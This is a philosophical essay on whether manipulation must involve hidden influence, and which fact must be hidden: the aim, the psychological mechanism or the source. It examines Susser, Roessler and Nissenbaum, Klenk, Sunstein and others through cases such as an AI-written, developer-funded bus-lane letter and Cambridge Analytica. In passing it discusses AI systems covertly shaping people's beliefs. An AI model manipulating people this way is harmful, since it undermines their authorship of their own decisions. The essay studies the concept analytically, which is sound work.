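# What must be hidden for an influence to count as manipulation

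## What it means to say that manipulation is hidden

Manipulation is a way of changing what another person thinks, feels or does. Examples include exaggerating the advantages of one option, making someone feel guilty for preferring another, nagging, and heightening a fear at the right moment. People who call such conduct manipulation usually mean to criticise it. Philosophers and political theorists have disagreed since the late 1970s about what these examples have in common. A popular answer is that the manipulator hides something. That answer is incomplete without an account of what the manipulator hides, and the candidates are quite different facts.

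In what follows, the influencer is the party who tries to change what a person thinks, feels or does, and the target is that person.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Many writers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion means influencing someone by offering reasons that they can examine and reject. Coercion means influencing someone by leaving them no acceptable alternative, as a robber does with a gun. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives an example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor could convince a patient that he needs a drug, or force him to take it. She could also let him see that a refusal would upset her, so that he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her, though he remains unconvinced that he needs it. Faden,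 Beauchamp and King called this in-between case manipulation.

Manipulation can't be defined as any influence that falls between argument and threat, because other kinds of influence fall there too. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) borrows the example of someone who dresses up for a job interview. The candidate offers no argument and makes no threat, yet hardly anyone would call the suit manipulative. Nudges are more contested. A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any or changing incentives much. For example, a cafeteria manager might put the fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might quote a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which nudges manipulate.

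The definition of manipulation matters in practice because medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, and the European Union's AI Act explicitly regulates it. The definition also affects which remedies look sensible. A disclaimer might end manipulation if manipulation is hidden influence, but it may do nothing if manipulation is a kind of social pressure. Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, compares rival definitions to searchlights, because each lights up some practices and leaves others in the dark.

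Some philosophers doubt that a definition is necessary. Anne Barnhill has argued that in much of applied ethics it is enough to identify the feature of an influence that people complain about and ask whether it is objectionable. This seems right for a single case, but it helps less with rules, which have to cover cases nobody has examined yet. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a 2024 Cardiff University blog post, defends general categories on similar grounds, arguing that there are too many concrete influences to evaluate one at a time.

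### The criterion, from Rudinow to Klenk

The hidden-influence criterion is the claim that an influence is manipulation only if something about it is hidden from the target. Klenk calls it the covertness thesis in *(Online) Manipulation*. Its main attraction is that it distinguishes manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. On this view, only a manipulator benefits from hiding something, because a persuader needs the target to see the reasons and a coercer needs the target to see the threat.

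The idea that manipulation is hidden appears early in the modern literature, but only as an aside. In a 1978 article, the philosopher Joel Rudinow remarked that persuasion and coercion both seem open, whereas manipulation seems "in some way more mysterious". He did not develop the remark, and instead defined manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness.

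Rudinow's best-known case, which Noggle (2021) quotes at length in *Manipulation in Politics*, is also hard to reconcile with the remark. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later the police bring him back, believing they have talked him out of suicide, and the clinic admits him. Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated both the police and the admitting officer. Yet Smith deceived only the police, since he had told the officer exactly what he was going to do and why. Anyone who accepts Rudinow's verdict on the officer therefore has a reason to doubt that manipulation must be hidden, unless leaving a person no acceptable alternative is a different phenomenon from influencing how they think, and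 only shares the name. Noggle treats that possibility as open.

The political theorist Robert Goodin came closer to a strict criterion. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) he wrote that manipulation in the strongest sense happens "invisibly", and he proposed that an influence is manipulative when it is both deceptive and contrary to the putative will of the people subject to it. Their putative will, as Noggle explains the term, is what they would have decided had nobody interfered. A deceptive pamphlet that merely confirms its readers in a decision they had already reached is therefore not manipulation, because it does not go against their putative will. Robert Wechsler, who reviewed the book in City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, objected that "putative" basically means "assumed", and that it is unclear how anyone could assume the will of a whole public, especially about matters it has never heard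 of.

Goodin understood deception broadly. Wechsler quotes him as describing manipulation as influence by "distorting or withholding information", which includes silence as well as lies. This description doesn't specify what the information must be about. A politician might withhold facts about the policy, about her own motives, or about who wrote her speech. More recent definitions often don't specify what must be hidden either. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, the most influential defenders of the criterion, define online manipulation in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative language models, describes manipulation as often covert, and within a few lines mentions both hidden intentions and targets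 who do not realise how or why their judgement is shifting.

Klenk (2024) asks whether the thing that must be hidden is the intended outcome of the influence, the psychological mechanism through which it is supposed to work, or how it was generated. He notes that, on the last option, any influence that comes from generative AI without a declaration to that effect would count as manipulative. He does not choose among the three because he goes on to reject the hiddenness criterion altogether. An earlier version of the list, by Jongepier and Klenk (2022) in *Online manipulation*, included the manipulator's intentions, the process of influence and the target outcome, but not how the influence was generated.

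Put together, the two lists yield three positions that someone could defend:

- On the **outcome reading**, the hidden fact is what the influencer wants the target to do, or why the influencer wants it.
- On the **mechanism reading**, the hidden fact is how the influence works on the target's mind.
- On the **source reading**, the hidden fact is who or what produced the content, or on whose behalf. This is a little wider than Klenk's phrase about generation, since it takes in a human ghostwriter or a silent paymaster as well as a machine.

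### The bus-lane letter

Suppose a city plans a bus lane, and a resident of the street receives a letter urging her to oppose it. The letter dwells on ambulances held up in traffic. The sender chose that theme because commercial data about her suggested that she looks after a father with a heart condition. An AI model wrote the letter, and a property developer who would lose parking spaces to the bus lane paid for it. Every sentence in the letter is true, so whether it is manipulative does not depend on ordinary lying.

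Any one of four facts may be hidden from her. The first is that the letter is meant to influence her. The sender could present it as a neutral summary of the plan and sway her only through the choice of facts. The second is what the sender wants and why. She might see that someone is trying to persuade her, but the letter asks only for "more consultation" while the sender hopes to kill the project and save the parking. The third is that the sender picked the ambulances with her father in mind. She might know the sender's aim and motive but assume that every household got the same page. The fourth is who is behind the letter. The sender might be open about the aim, the motive and the use of her data, but sign the letter with the name of a residents' group and not mention the developer or the AI model.

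Sledge (2026), in *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*, reported a case close to this last version. As Knoxville residents grew unhappy with the company Flock, it got help from Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group that uses AI to rally public support. The group faces accusations of astroturfing, which means passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous local one.

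The three readings sort the versions of the letter as follows. "Possible" means the letter meets the condition and may be manipulation, depending on what else manipulation requires.

| What is hidden from the resident | Outcome reading | Mechanism reading | Source reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the letter is meant to influence her | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| What the sender wants, and why | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
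| That data about her guided the fear appeal | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| That a developer paid and an AI model wrote it | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible |
| Nothing | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The top row has two entries because someone who does not notice an attempt to influence her cannot know its aim or how it works. The table also separates things that are usually hidden together. Hiding who is paying usually hides the motive too, because a resident who does not know about the developer will probably not guess that the aim is parking. To test the source reading by itself, we have to imagine a letter that real campaigns seldom send, one that admits to a commercial interest in parking and leaves out only whose interest it is and what wrote the text.

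### Four distinctions that are easy to lose

Whichever fact is supposed to be hidden, "manipulation is hidden influence" can still mean several things, and an objection to one meaning may not apply to the others.

A condition is necessary for manipulation if nothing counts as manipulation without it, and sufficient if everything that meets it counts. On the hidden-influence criterion, hiddenness is necessary. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists at your operation. She affects you without your noticing but does not manipulate you, so hiddenness is not sufficient. Defenders of the criterion can readily accept this. There is also a weaker claim, that manipulation is typically hidden, which no single example could refute. Jongepier and Klenk attribute this weaker claim to Rudinow, and the water-tower case supports their reading.

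Accounts of manipulation disagree about whether the influencer must succeed in hiding something or only try to. Suppose the resident sees through the letter at once. If manipulation requires that something stay hidden, the sender has only attempted it. If trying to hide something is enough, the sender acted manipulatively whether or not the resident was fooled. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) takes the first view and treats manipulation as a "success concept", meaning that it has either taken place or it has not. Some of the disagreement may be about two different things, since a person can behave manipulatively towards someone without succeeding in manipulating them.

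Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count an influence as hidden only if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Suppose the back of the letter names the developer who paid for it, but the resident never turns the page over. She is unaware of the source but could easily have found it, so by this standard the influence is probably not hidden. If the developer had instead paid through a chain of shell companies, she could not easily have found out. If only awareness mattered, the same letter would be hidden from one neighbour and not from the next, depending on who read the small print. There may also be different kinds of awareness. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that people can know in a detached way that a platform is manipulating them, yet stop being aware of it while they are absorbed in using the platform.

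A fact can be hidden because someone conceals it, because someone leaves it unsaid, or because nobody knows it. A sender who answers "no developer is involved" conceals the source, while one who never mentions the developer leaves it unsaid. Goodin separated lying from secrecy in this way and observed that secrecy is safer for a politician, because nobody can catch him in a lie. The account of behavioural advertising just mentioned also covers influencers who merely "disregarded" the fact that the target was unaware of some aspect of the influence.

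But a fact can also be hidden without anyone hiding it. Suppose the AI model produced a thousand drafts and the sender mailed the one that did best in trials. If nobody knows why it did best, the mechanism is hidden from the sender as well as the resident. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness in a way that includes this case, as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The paper adds that many systems may already qualify because people understand them so poorly. This is much broader than the ordinary idea of a manipulator with a secret, since it covers cases where nobody knows how the influence works and it is no longer obvious whom to blame.

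### How cases test a definition

Most philosophical work on manipulation uses what Jongepier and Klenk call the method of cases. Someone proposes conditions for manipulation, someone else describes a situation, and both check whether the conditions classify it the way they would themselves. A false positive is a case that a definition wrongly counts as manipulation, as the nurse would be if manipulation were defined only as hidden influence. A false negative is a case that a definition wrongly leaves out. For example, a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither what he wants nor how he means to get it, but many people would still say that he is manipulating them.

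The method has known weaknesses. It relies on intuitions, and other people may not share those of philosophers in rich Western countries. A defender can also dispute a counterexample instead of giving up the definition, for instance by reclassifying an open guilt trip as mild coercion. The search for a definition may itself be misguided. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, maps manipulation in relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion, but elsewhere in the book he denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures it. He thinks influences only resemble the clear examples more or less closely. Klenk adds that accuracy need not be the sole standard, since a definition might also be worth adopting because it is workable or directs attention to real harms. He says it is unresolved how much weight such considerations deserve against accuracy.

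Still, cases can test the three readings, because each makes a claim strong enough to be refuted. A necessary condition is refuted by one genuine false negative, meaning a case of manipulation that doesn't meet the condition, but not by any number of false positives. If the letter is manipulative when only the use of her data is hidden, the outcome reading and the source reading are both wrong. If it is also manipulative when only the developer and the AI model are hidden, the mechanism reading is wrong too, leaving only the looser claim that something must be hidden. That claim would fail only if the letter in the bottom row of the table, which discloses everything and frightens her anyway, still seems manipulative.

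## Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's case that manipulation must be hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended the hidden-influence criterion twice in 2019. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* is a short paper for policymakers. *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, is much longer and contains most of the philosophy. Both respond to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters.

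### The argument from authorship

The Georgetown article gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She could argue that people shop later in summer, so late shifts will bring in more commission, or she could offer overtime pay. If neither works, she could threaten to sack anyone who refuses. In each case the staff know what she wants and what she is doing to get it, and they still make the decision themselves. This is true even of the threat, since some people have refused at gunpoint, and those who give in to a threat can say afterwards exactly why they did.

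Manipulation, on this view, interferes with the deciding itself. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum say that it deprives people of authorship over their actions, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. He is only part author because other people influence everyone all the time. A decision can still be a person's own if she acts on reasons that she herself treats as authoritative. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

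1. Manipulating someone means taking away some of her authorship over a decision.
2. Someone who knows about an influence can treat it as one more consideration. She can weigh it, discount it or guard against it.
3. A decision she reaches in this way is still her own.
4. Someone who does not know about an influence can do none of this, so it can steer her without passing through her judgement.
5. Only a hidden influence can therefore take away authorship, and so manipulation must be hidden.

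The argument depends on awareness and has little to do with rationality. The philosopher Allen Wood had described manipulation as bypassing a person's rational decision-making. Susser and colleagues reply that people can be swayed irrationally without being manipulated, and can be manipulated into a rational choice. Their view therefore allows that people can sometimes be manipulated with true information.

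Step 2 is the weakest. People can know about an influence without being able to weigh it. A shopper may know that a price of £9.99 is meant to look lower than £10 and still feel that it is lower. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum meet such worries with a dilemma, which they also apply to the open guilt trips and temptations that other philosophers offer as counterexamples. If you can't resist an influence you know about, it has coerced you, and if you can resist but don't, you have only acted on bad reasons. But the first half of the dilemma fits badly with their own account of coercion. Someone who can't resist a drink still has the acceptable alternative of not drinking, even though she lacks the strength to take it.

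Step 1 needs support too, since anyone who thinks of manipulation as a kind of pressure will reject it. Its main support is Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's remark that people who have been coerced feel used, while people who find out that they have been manipulated feel played. That sounds right, but nobody can find out about an influence that was open from the start, so the feeling can't show that open influences never manipulate.

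### Martinis and articles

Much of the argument's appeal comes from two cases. In the martini case, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends, who don't want to be the only ones drinking, parade the finest martinis in front of you. In the article case, different friends hear that you plan to spend the evening drinking. You agree that you shouldn't, and they know that you worry about your weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol on Facebook and Twitter, expecting you to see them. Unaware of the plan, you read the articles and decide not to drink. According to Susser and colleagues, only the friends who shared the articles manipulated you.

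They designed this pair of cases to refute Robert Noggle's theory that manipulators push a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals, such as believing what is true and wanting what one has reason to want. The martinis push you away from those ideals and the articles push you towards them, so if both verdicts are right, Noggle's theory gets both cases wrong. The three argue that the real difference is that you knew what the friends with the martinis were trying to do.

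The cases also differ in method, since the martinis tempt you while the articles inform you. A fairer comparison keeps the method fixed and changes only what you know. Suppose your friends secretly pay a waiter to keep carrying martinis past your table. This seems manipulative, and more so than if they did it openly, which supports the hidden-influence criterion. Now suppose your friends share the articles and tell you that they hope to keep you sober tonight. This is clearly not manipulative, but it is much less clear that sharing the articles would be manipulative if they kept that aim secret.

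The articles are true, they bear on your decision, and they help you do what you already think you should. That looks like rational persuasion, even by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition. Yet they say you would feel manipulated on learning of the plan because you would realise that "someone else's reasons" had motivated you. This seems to confuse your friends' reason for posting the articles, which was that they wanted you sober, with your reason for staying sober, which was your own worry about the calories and your weight.

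Their account of autonomy supports the same conclusion. It requires only that a person could, on reflection, roughly explain their reasons for an action and endorse them. You could easily do both here, and you would not be confused about why you ordered water. By contrast, the short paper compares the target of well-meaning manipulation to someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes one day, leaving him pleased but confused and suspicious about the cause.

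A better defence of the verdict is that the secrecy distorts your evidence. If several friends share similar articles on one evening, you may think that the subject is in the news, or that each friend came to it independently. You would give the articles less weight if you knew that the friends had coordinated. But this defence covers only versions of the case in which the secrecy creates a false impression that matters, so it does not cover a single friend who shares a single article. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could also say that the friends manipulated you and were right to, since they hold that a large enough benefit can justify the harm that manipulation always does. Even so, the article case is at best a borderline case of manipulation. That is awkward for their account, because this is the one of the two cases that has to show that hiding an otherwise respectable influence can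 make it manipulative.

### Their other examples hide other things

The friends in the article case hide that they are trying to influence you at all. In other examples, the target knows or may know that someone is trying to influence them, but something else is hidden.

The state of Minnesota tried to encourage nonpayers to pay their taxes by telling its citizens that 90% of Minnesotans do. Susser and colleagues call this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state presented it, because the message's purpose may have been hidden even though the figure was true.

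In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the tools were for targeting adverts. If Facebook did target them this way, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think it was manipulative beyond doubt, because few of the teenagers would have known why they were seeing that advert then. A teenager can recognise an advert and know that the brand wants her money without knowing that a guess about her mood decided when it appeared.

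Cambridge Analytica is a similar case. It claimed to have profiles of about 220 million American voters and to match messages to their personalities. A whistleblower said it had targeted people's "inner demons". Voters who saw its adverts could presumably tell that someone wanted their vote, but had little reason to suspect that the adverts were tailored to them, or how.

Uber is harder to classify. Susser's solo paper *Invisible Influence* relies on research by Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat into the coloured maps that show the company's drivers where demand is high. The maps once gave the exact extra pay in each area. In October 2015 Uber kept the colours but dropped the figures, so drivers who had learned to head for the red areas no longer knew what they would earn there. The Georgetown article counts the maps as clearly manipulative because they mix current demand with predicted demand.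 Drivers know who made the map and can guess that Uber wants them on the road, but they don't know how much work is waiting for them, which is a fact about the world.

Uber's app lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, and tells drivers who try to log off that they are, say, $10 short of a round-looking total. Both features exploit known weaknesses, but Susser and colleagues decline to call the queueing obviously manipulative and conclude that the reminders are not manipulative, mainly because nothing is hidden. They would worry if Uber secretly tied the earnings targets to drivers' unpaid bills.

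This leniency is hard to reconcile with what they write about cafeterias. In the short paper, they say that putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness and uses a bias. But a driver probably understands the psychology of arbitrary goals no better than a diner understands the psychology of food placement. The most likely explanation for the different judgments is that the driver notices an attempt to influence him and the diner doesn't. If so, the judgments in these two cases depend on whether the person is aware of the attempt, not on whether he knows the details of the mechanism.

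In another example, from Susser's solo paper, the fitness app Garmin Connect detects that someone has walked less than usual and shows her a list of healthy habits, one of which is a disguised advert for a $40 sleep programme. The table compares these examples with the three readings.

| Example | What the target does not know | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Friends share articles | That they are trying to influence her | Outcome or mechanism |
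| Minnesota's tax message | What the message is for | Outcome |
| Adverts for vulnerable teenagers | That her mood decided the timing | Mechanism |
| Cambridge Analytica | That a profile of her shaped the message | Mechanism |
| Garmin's list of habits | That one item is a paid advert | Outcome or source |
| Uber's maps | How much demand there is | None directly |

No single reading fits the whole table. When Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum discuss remedies in the short paper, they ask for all three facts at once. They write that telling people they are targets of manipulation is not enough to neutralise it, because people would also have to understand who the manipulator is, which strategies the manipulator is using, and why. That may be good advice for a regulator, but it would be far too broad as a definition, since people almost never know all of this about the influences on them.

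### Sunstein's objection and the reliable-assumptions test

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, argued in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) that hiding is common in manipulation but does not define it. He complained that it is unclear "what transparency even means" here. One of his examples is the graphic health warning on a cigarette packet. Anyone can see the frightening photograph, and a government that requires it will probably have asked for public comment first, but smokers don't know the psychology that makes the photograph work. In a 2016 book, which the Georgetown article discusses, he asked whether a government must disclose that psychology too. If it must, almost every influence is hidden, and if it need not, defenders of the criterion have to say which facts may stay unknown.

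Sunstein also offered cases in which disclosure doesn't help. A cinema might announce that its film contains subliminal advertising. A health campaign might warn that some behaviour triples the risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Neither case threatens the criterion much, because something is still hidden in both. The audience knows that there are subliminal messages but can't notice any of them, and the campaign leaves out the baseline risk, which would show how small the increase is. The question about the cigarette packet is a more serious challenge to the criterion.

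In reply, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum concede that people never know everything that shapes their choices. People cope by relying on assumptions that usually hold. They count an influence as hidden when it defeats such assumptions. A smoker who sees the photograph assumes that health officials want her to stop, and that they are using disgust as well as information. She is right, so the influence is not hidden from her. Suppose instead that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to require the photographs, hoping that people would give up smoking and take up drinking. The packets would look the same, but the public would rightly feel manipulated.

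This is a good reply. It explains why a government need not describe the psychology behind its warnings on every packet. It also accounts for the table, because the hidden fact can be whichever one people were relying on. The outcome, mechanism and source readings would then be special cases, and none would be right in general. The reply also explains why only some secret motives make an influence manipulative. Suppose brewers had lobbied legally for the warnings, with the same unspoken hope, and honest officials had adopted them on medical grounds. The brewers' motive would be just as secret, but the smoker's assumption about the officials would be true, and it would be odd to say that anyone had manipulated her.

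The bribery story is less persuasive than it looks. Bribery is wrong whether or not it manipulates anyone, so some of the public's anger would be about corruption. It is also unclear which decision the lobby has manipulated. A smoker who quits because of the photograph has a good reason to quit, whoever paid for it. The lobby secretly hopes to influence what she does next, but the packet doesn't mention alcohol.

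### Assumptions people make and assumptions they are entitled to make

The test is ambiguous. Susser and colleagues write that people "assume—and ought to be able to assume" that they are not living on the set of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his life is a television programme. What people assume and what they ought to be able to assume usually coincide, but when they don't, the test gives different results.

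Suppose an influence is hidden when it defeats an assumption that people actually make and that usually holds. Then whether an influence is hidden depends on custom. A voter who assumes that her neighbours see the same political adverts as she does is misled when a campaign tailors them. Once everyone expects tailoring, nobody makes that assumption, and the same adverts no longer count as hidden influence. A practice could stop being manipulative just by becoming common, and this might happen with AI-written text as readers come to expect it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum partly accept this. In the short paper they allow that some of Uber's and Lyft's practices may not be manipulative, because people are savvy and many probably understand what they are facing. But one of their main fears is that manipulative strategies will become so common that people stop noticing them, and it would be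 strange if that also stopped them from being manipulative. This version doesn't help naive people either. A customer who assumes that a car salesman is an impartial adviser is usually wrong, so a salesman who exploits that assumption defeats no reliable one, and his influence doesn't count as hidden.

A defender can answer that expecting a practice in general is different from recognising it when it happens. A teenager might know that adverts follow her moods and still not realise that she is seeing this one because she felt like a failure tonight. That seems correct, and it preserves the verdict on Facebook. But the answer relies only on what she is aware of, not on reliable assumptions, so Sunstein's question arises again, because the smoker is also unaware of much of how this particular photograph is affecting her.

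Whether an influence is hidden could instead depend on what people are entitled to assume, rather than what they actually assume. A practice would then not stop counting as hidden just because it became common. Citizens of a corrupt state, for example, are entitled to honest health warnings even if none of them expects any. But someone would have to work out what people are entitled to assume, which would make "hidden" a partly moral term. Calling tailored political adverts hidden could not then settle whether they are acceptable, because much of that dispute is about what voters are entitled to expect.

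Susser and colleagues make much the same complaint about Sunstein, who counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. They point out that "sufficiently" is a value judgement. Sunstein says that when police trick a kidnapper to save his victim, they manipulate him justifiably. But if the trick was justified, Susser and colleagues argue, the police engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as they should have, so by Sunstein's definition they did not manipulate him. Sunstein had already answered this in a footnote to his 2015 draft, where he wrote that "sufficiently" describes how much reflection is involved, not whether the influence is justified.

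The kidnapper case is at least as much of a problem for the reliable-assumptions test. He is arguably not entitled to assume that the police will be honest with him. If he isn't, their trick defeats no assumption he was entitled to make, so it is not hidden under the test, even though Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum insist that it is manipulation. They could reply that entitlements come from general norms of honest dealing, which still apply when one party has committed a crime. That may work, but their idea of hiddenness would then depend on values as much as Sunstein's idea of sufficiency does.

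### Two points on which the papers differ

The papers differ on whether manipulation has to exploit a weakness. In the short paper, targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities is part of the definition. In the Georgetown article, exploiting vulnerabilities is a means of imposing a hidden influence, and hiddenness is described as strictly the only necessary condition, although the article also requires that the influencer intend the hiding. Suppose a host gradually turns the music down at midnight, hoping that her guests will leave without noticing why. She seems to manipulate them by the Georgetown definition, but the short paper's definition can exclude her case because she exploits no real weakness. It can perhaps also exclude the friends who share articles, unless a worry about weight is a vulnerability and true information exploits it.

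The narrower definition classifies cases more sensibly, but it weakens the argument from authorship, which was supposed to show that hiding an influence is what takes a decision away from someone. If a hidden influence is harmless until it exploits a weakness, then exploitation is partly responsible for taking the decision away, and a critic can ask whether exploitation would be enough without the hiding.

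The papers also move between attempted and successful hiding. The short paper calls attempted covertness "central to manipulation", then adds that, strictly speaking, the manipulator succeeds only if the target stays unaware. The Georgetown article treats manipulation as requiring success, but because success is so hard to prove, it mostly discusses "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. It recommends identifying these practices by asking whether the influencer was trying to conceal something.

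Klenk reads Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum as holding that an influence is manipulation only if it succeeds in staying hidden, and he objects to the consequences of this view. Suppose a car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by subtly playing on a buyer's pride, and the buyer sees through it. On this view, the salesman did not manipulate the buyer. Klenk finds it odd that whether the salesman's act was manipulation should depend on the buyer's alertness or luck. He also worries that the view gives victims a duty to see through their manipulators, and that it will encourage governments to educate the public when they should restrain the influencers.

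The objection is weaker than it first appears. Many ordinary concepts depend on how the other person responds. Someone who tries to deceive you has succeeded only if you end up believing something false. Likewise, the salesman attempted to manipulate the buyer, and the attempt is bad enough to criticise and perhaps to regulate. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also don't draw the policy conclusion that Klenk fears. They want people to understand online influence better, but they write that individuals can't be left to fend it off alone, and that regulators should start with the few powerful companies that control the tools.

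### Is hidden influence just deception?

Susser and colleagues define deceiving someone as causing her to hold a false belief. In their view, nearly all deception is manipulation, but much manipulation involves no deception. A man who wants his partner to clean the house might lie and say that her mother is coming to visit, but he could also subtly bring up something she already feels guilty about. Susser and colleagues therefore speak of hidden influence where Robert Goodin spoke of deceptive influence. They also drop his requirement that the target act against her putative will, since a hidden influence can interfere with how someone decides even if she would have made the same choice without it.

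Klenk doubts that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum can separate hidden influence from deception. He argues that someone who hides his aims or means misleads the target about them, and that this is already deception in a broad sense, whether the target has a false view of the influencer's intentions or no view at all. If he is right and all manipulation is hidden, then all manipulation is deceptive.

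The broad sense counts people as deceiving us about everything they leave us ignorant of, which we wouldn't normally say. But the reliable-assumptions test strengthens Klenk's case, because it brings in ordinary false beliefs. The resident who receives the bus-lane letter falsely assumes that every household got the same page. She relies on that assumption, and the sender benefits from her mistake. Whether the sender has deceived her then depends only on whether letting a false belief stand is as bad as planting one. Hiding an influence differs more clearly from deceiving someone when the target has no relevant belief at all, as with a subliminal image, or a tray of fruit that a diner reaches for without wondering who put it there.

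## The view that the intended outcome or purpose must be hidden

The view that the intended outcome or purpose must be hidden combines two claims. One is that the influencer's aim must be hidden, meaning that the target does not know what he wants her to do. The other is that his motive must be hidden, meaning that she knows what he wants her to do but not why.

Moti Gorin's 2012 workshop draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, gives an example that fits this view. David and Jack are both interested in Susan. Jack prefers to date fellow Catholics and doesn't know that Susan is one. David saw her go into a synagogue, and he knows she was only meeting the rabbi about a charity fundraiser. Over lunch he tells Jack that he saw her there, expecting Jack to conclude that she is Jewish and lose interest. Jack doesn't know that David is steering him, so David's aim is hidden.

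In the other example, Carlos tells his boss Lucinda that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes this, but after a worrying performance review he would have said it even if he had thought her incompetent. Lucinda may notice that the compliment is winning her over, but she doesn't realise that Carlos gave it only for that reason. Both men say something true, so if they manipulate anyone, they do it by hiding a purpose.

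### Three versions of the view

In a 2019 article, the philosopher Radim Bělohrad argued that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". On his view, she must give the impression of wanting something else, not merely keep quiet about what she wants. He thinks that someone who tries to manipulate and fails has still met every condition for manipulation, just as a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it. His version therefore avoids Klenk's complaint about the car salesman whose buyer sees through him.

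In *On the concept of political manipulation*, the political theorist Gregory Whitfield (2022) wants a single concept to cover many political acts that fall short of coercion. His examples include a lobbying group that prints its marketing to look like utility bills, and a committee that redraws an electoral map to confine the opposition's support to fewer districts. By his definition, which Noggle quotes, a manipulator tries to get someone to want, intend or do something other than what the manipulator takes her will to be, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions towards her. This definition seems to require less than Bělohrad's, since an influencer can obscure an intention without pretending to have a different one.

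Gorin proposes a norm of transparency. In the published wording, which Klenk quotes, people should not hide their intentions in an interaction when these are "relevant to the intentions or interests of the person" they are dealing with. Gorin does not intend this as a definition of manipulation. He thinks deceptive manipulators exploit our expectation that others will follow the norm, but he doesn't think all manipulators break it, and he gives the example of a man who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink. Read literally, the norm is the broadest of the three proposals, since someone can hide a relevant intention just by saying nothing.

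### How a hidden purpose disarms scrutiny

People don't have time to examine every claim closely, so they decide how carefully to check one partly by asking who is making it and what that person wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to explain why a hidden intention might matter: someone who knows you are trying to influence her, but mistakes your purpose, may not stop to consider whether she should resist. Several trials have tested how far disclosing a purpose puts people on guard.

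The best case for the view is Iago. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago persuades his general, Othello, that Othello's wife Desdemona is sleeping with Cassio, the officer who was promoted over Iago. He starts with hesitations and half-finished remarks. Othello says these alarm him because, although such pauses would be a familiar trick in a disloyal man, in an honest man they suggest terrible knowledge that he is struggling to hold back. Othello's reasoning is quite good, since he knows that the same behaviour means different things depending on its purpose, but he mistakes Iago's purpose.

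The play also shows that a hidden motive can matter even when the aim is plain. Iago hides both at first, but by the fourth act he openly tells Othello to strangle Desdemona in her bed. Othello knows what Iago wants him to do, but still believes that Iago is acting as his friend. If manipulation required a hidden aim, Iago would no longer be manipulating Othello when he urges the murder.

But Iago also lies. He plants Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's lodgings and invents a dream in which Cassio gave the affair away. To isolate the effect of the hidden motive, suppose that the affair was real and that Iago reported only what he had seen, while still hoping to ruin Othello. Iago would be just as malicious, but Othello would have good evidence, and learning of the malice might lead him to reject a true report. A hidden motive does the most damage when the target has to rely on the influencer's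 word or judgement, and less when she can check the evidence herself.

The same distinction helps with a harder case from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*. A politician who doesn't care about the environment at all finds out that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins the election. Klenk counts this as manipulation. But the voters had to decide both whether the environment deserves protection and whether to put her in office. Her arguments on the first question are as good as they would be from anyone else. Her indifference is highly relevant to the second, because in office she will make decisions that voters can't easily supervise. If she manipulated them, she manipulated them into voting for her, not into caring about the environment. Likewise, Carlos's motive doesn't affect whether the reorganisation was brilliant, but it matters a lot to how warmly Lucinda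 should feel towards him.

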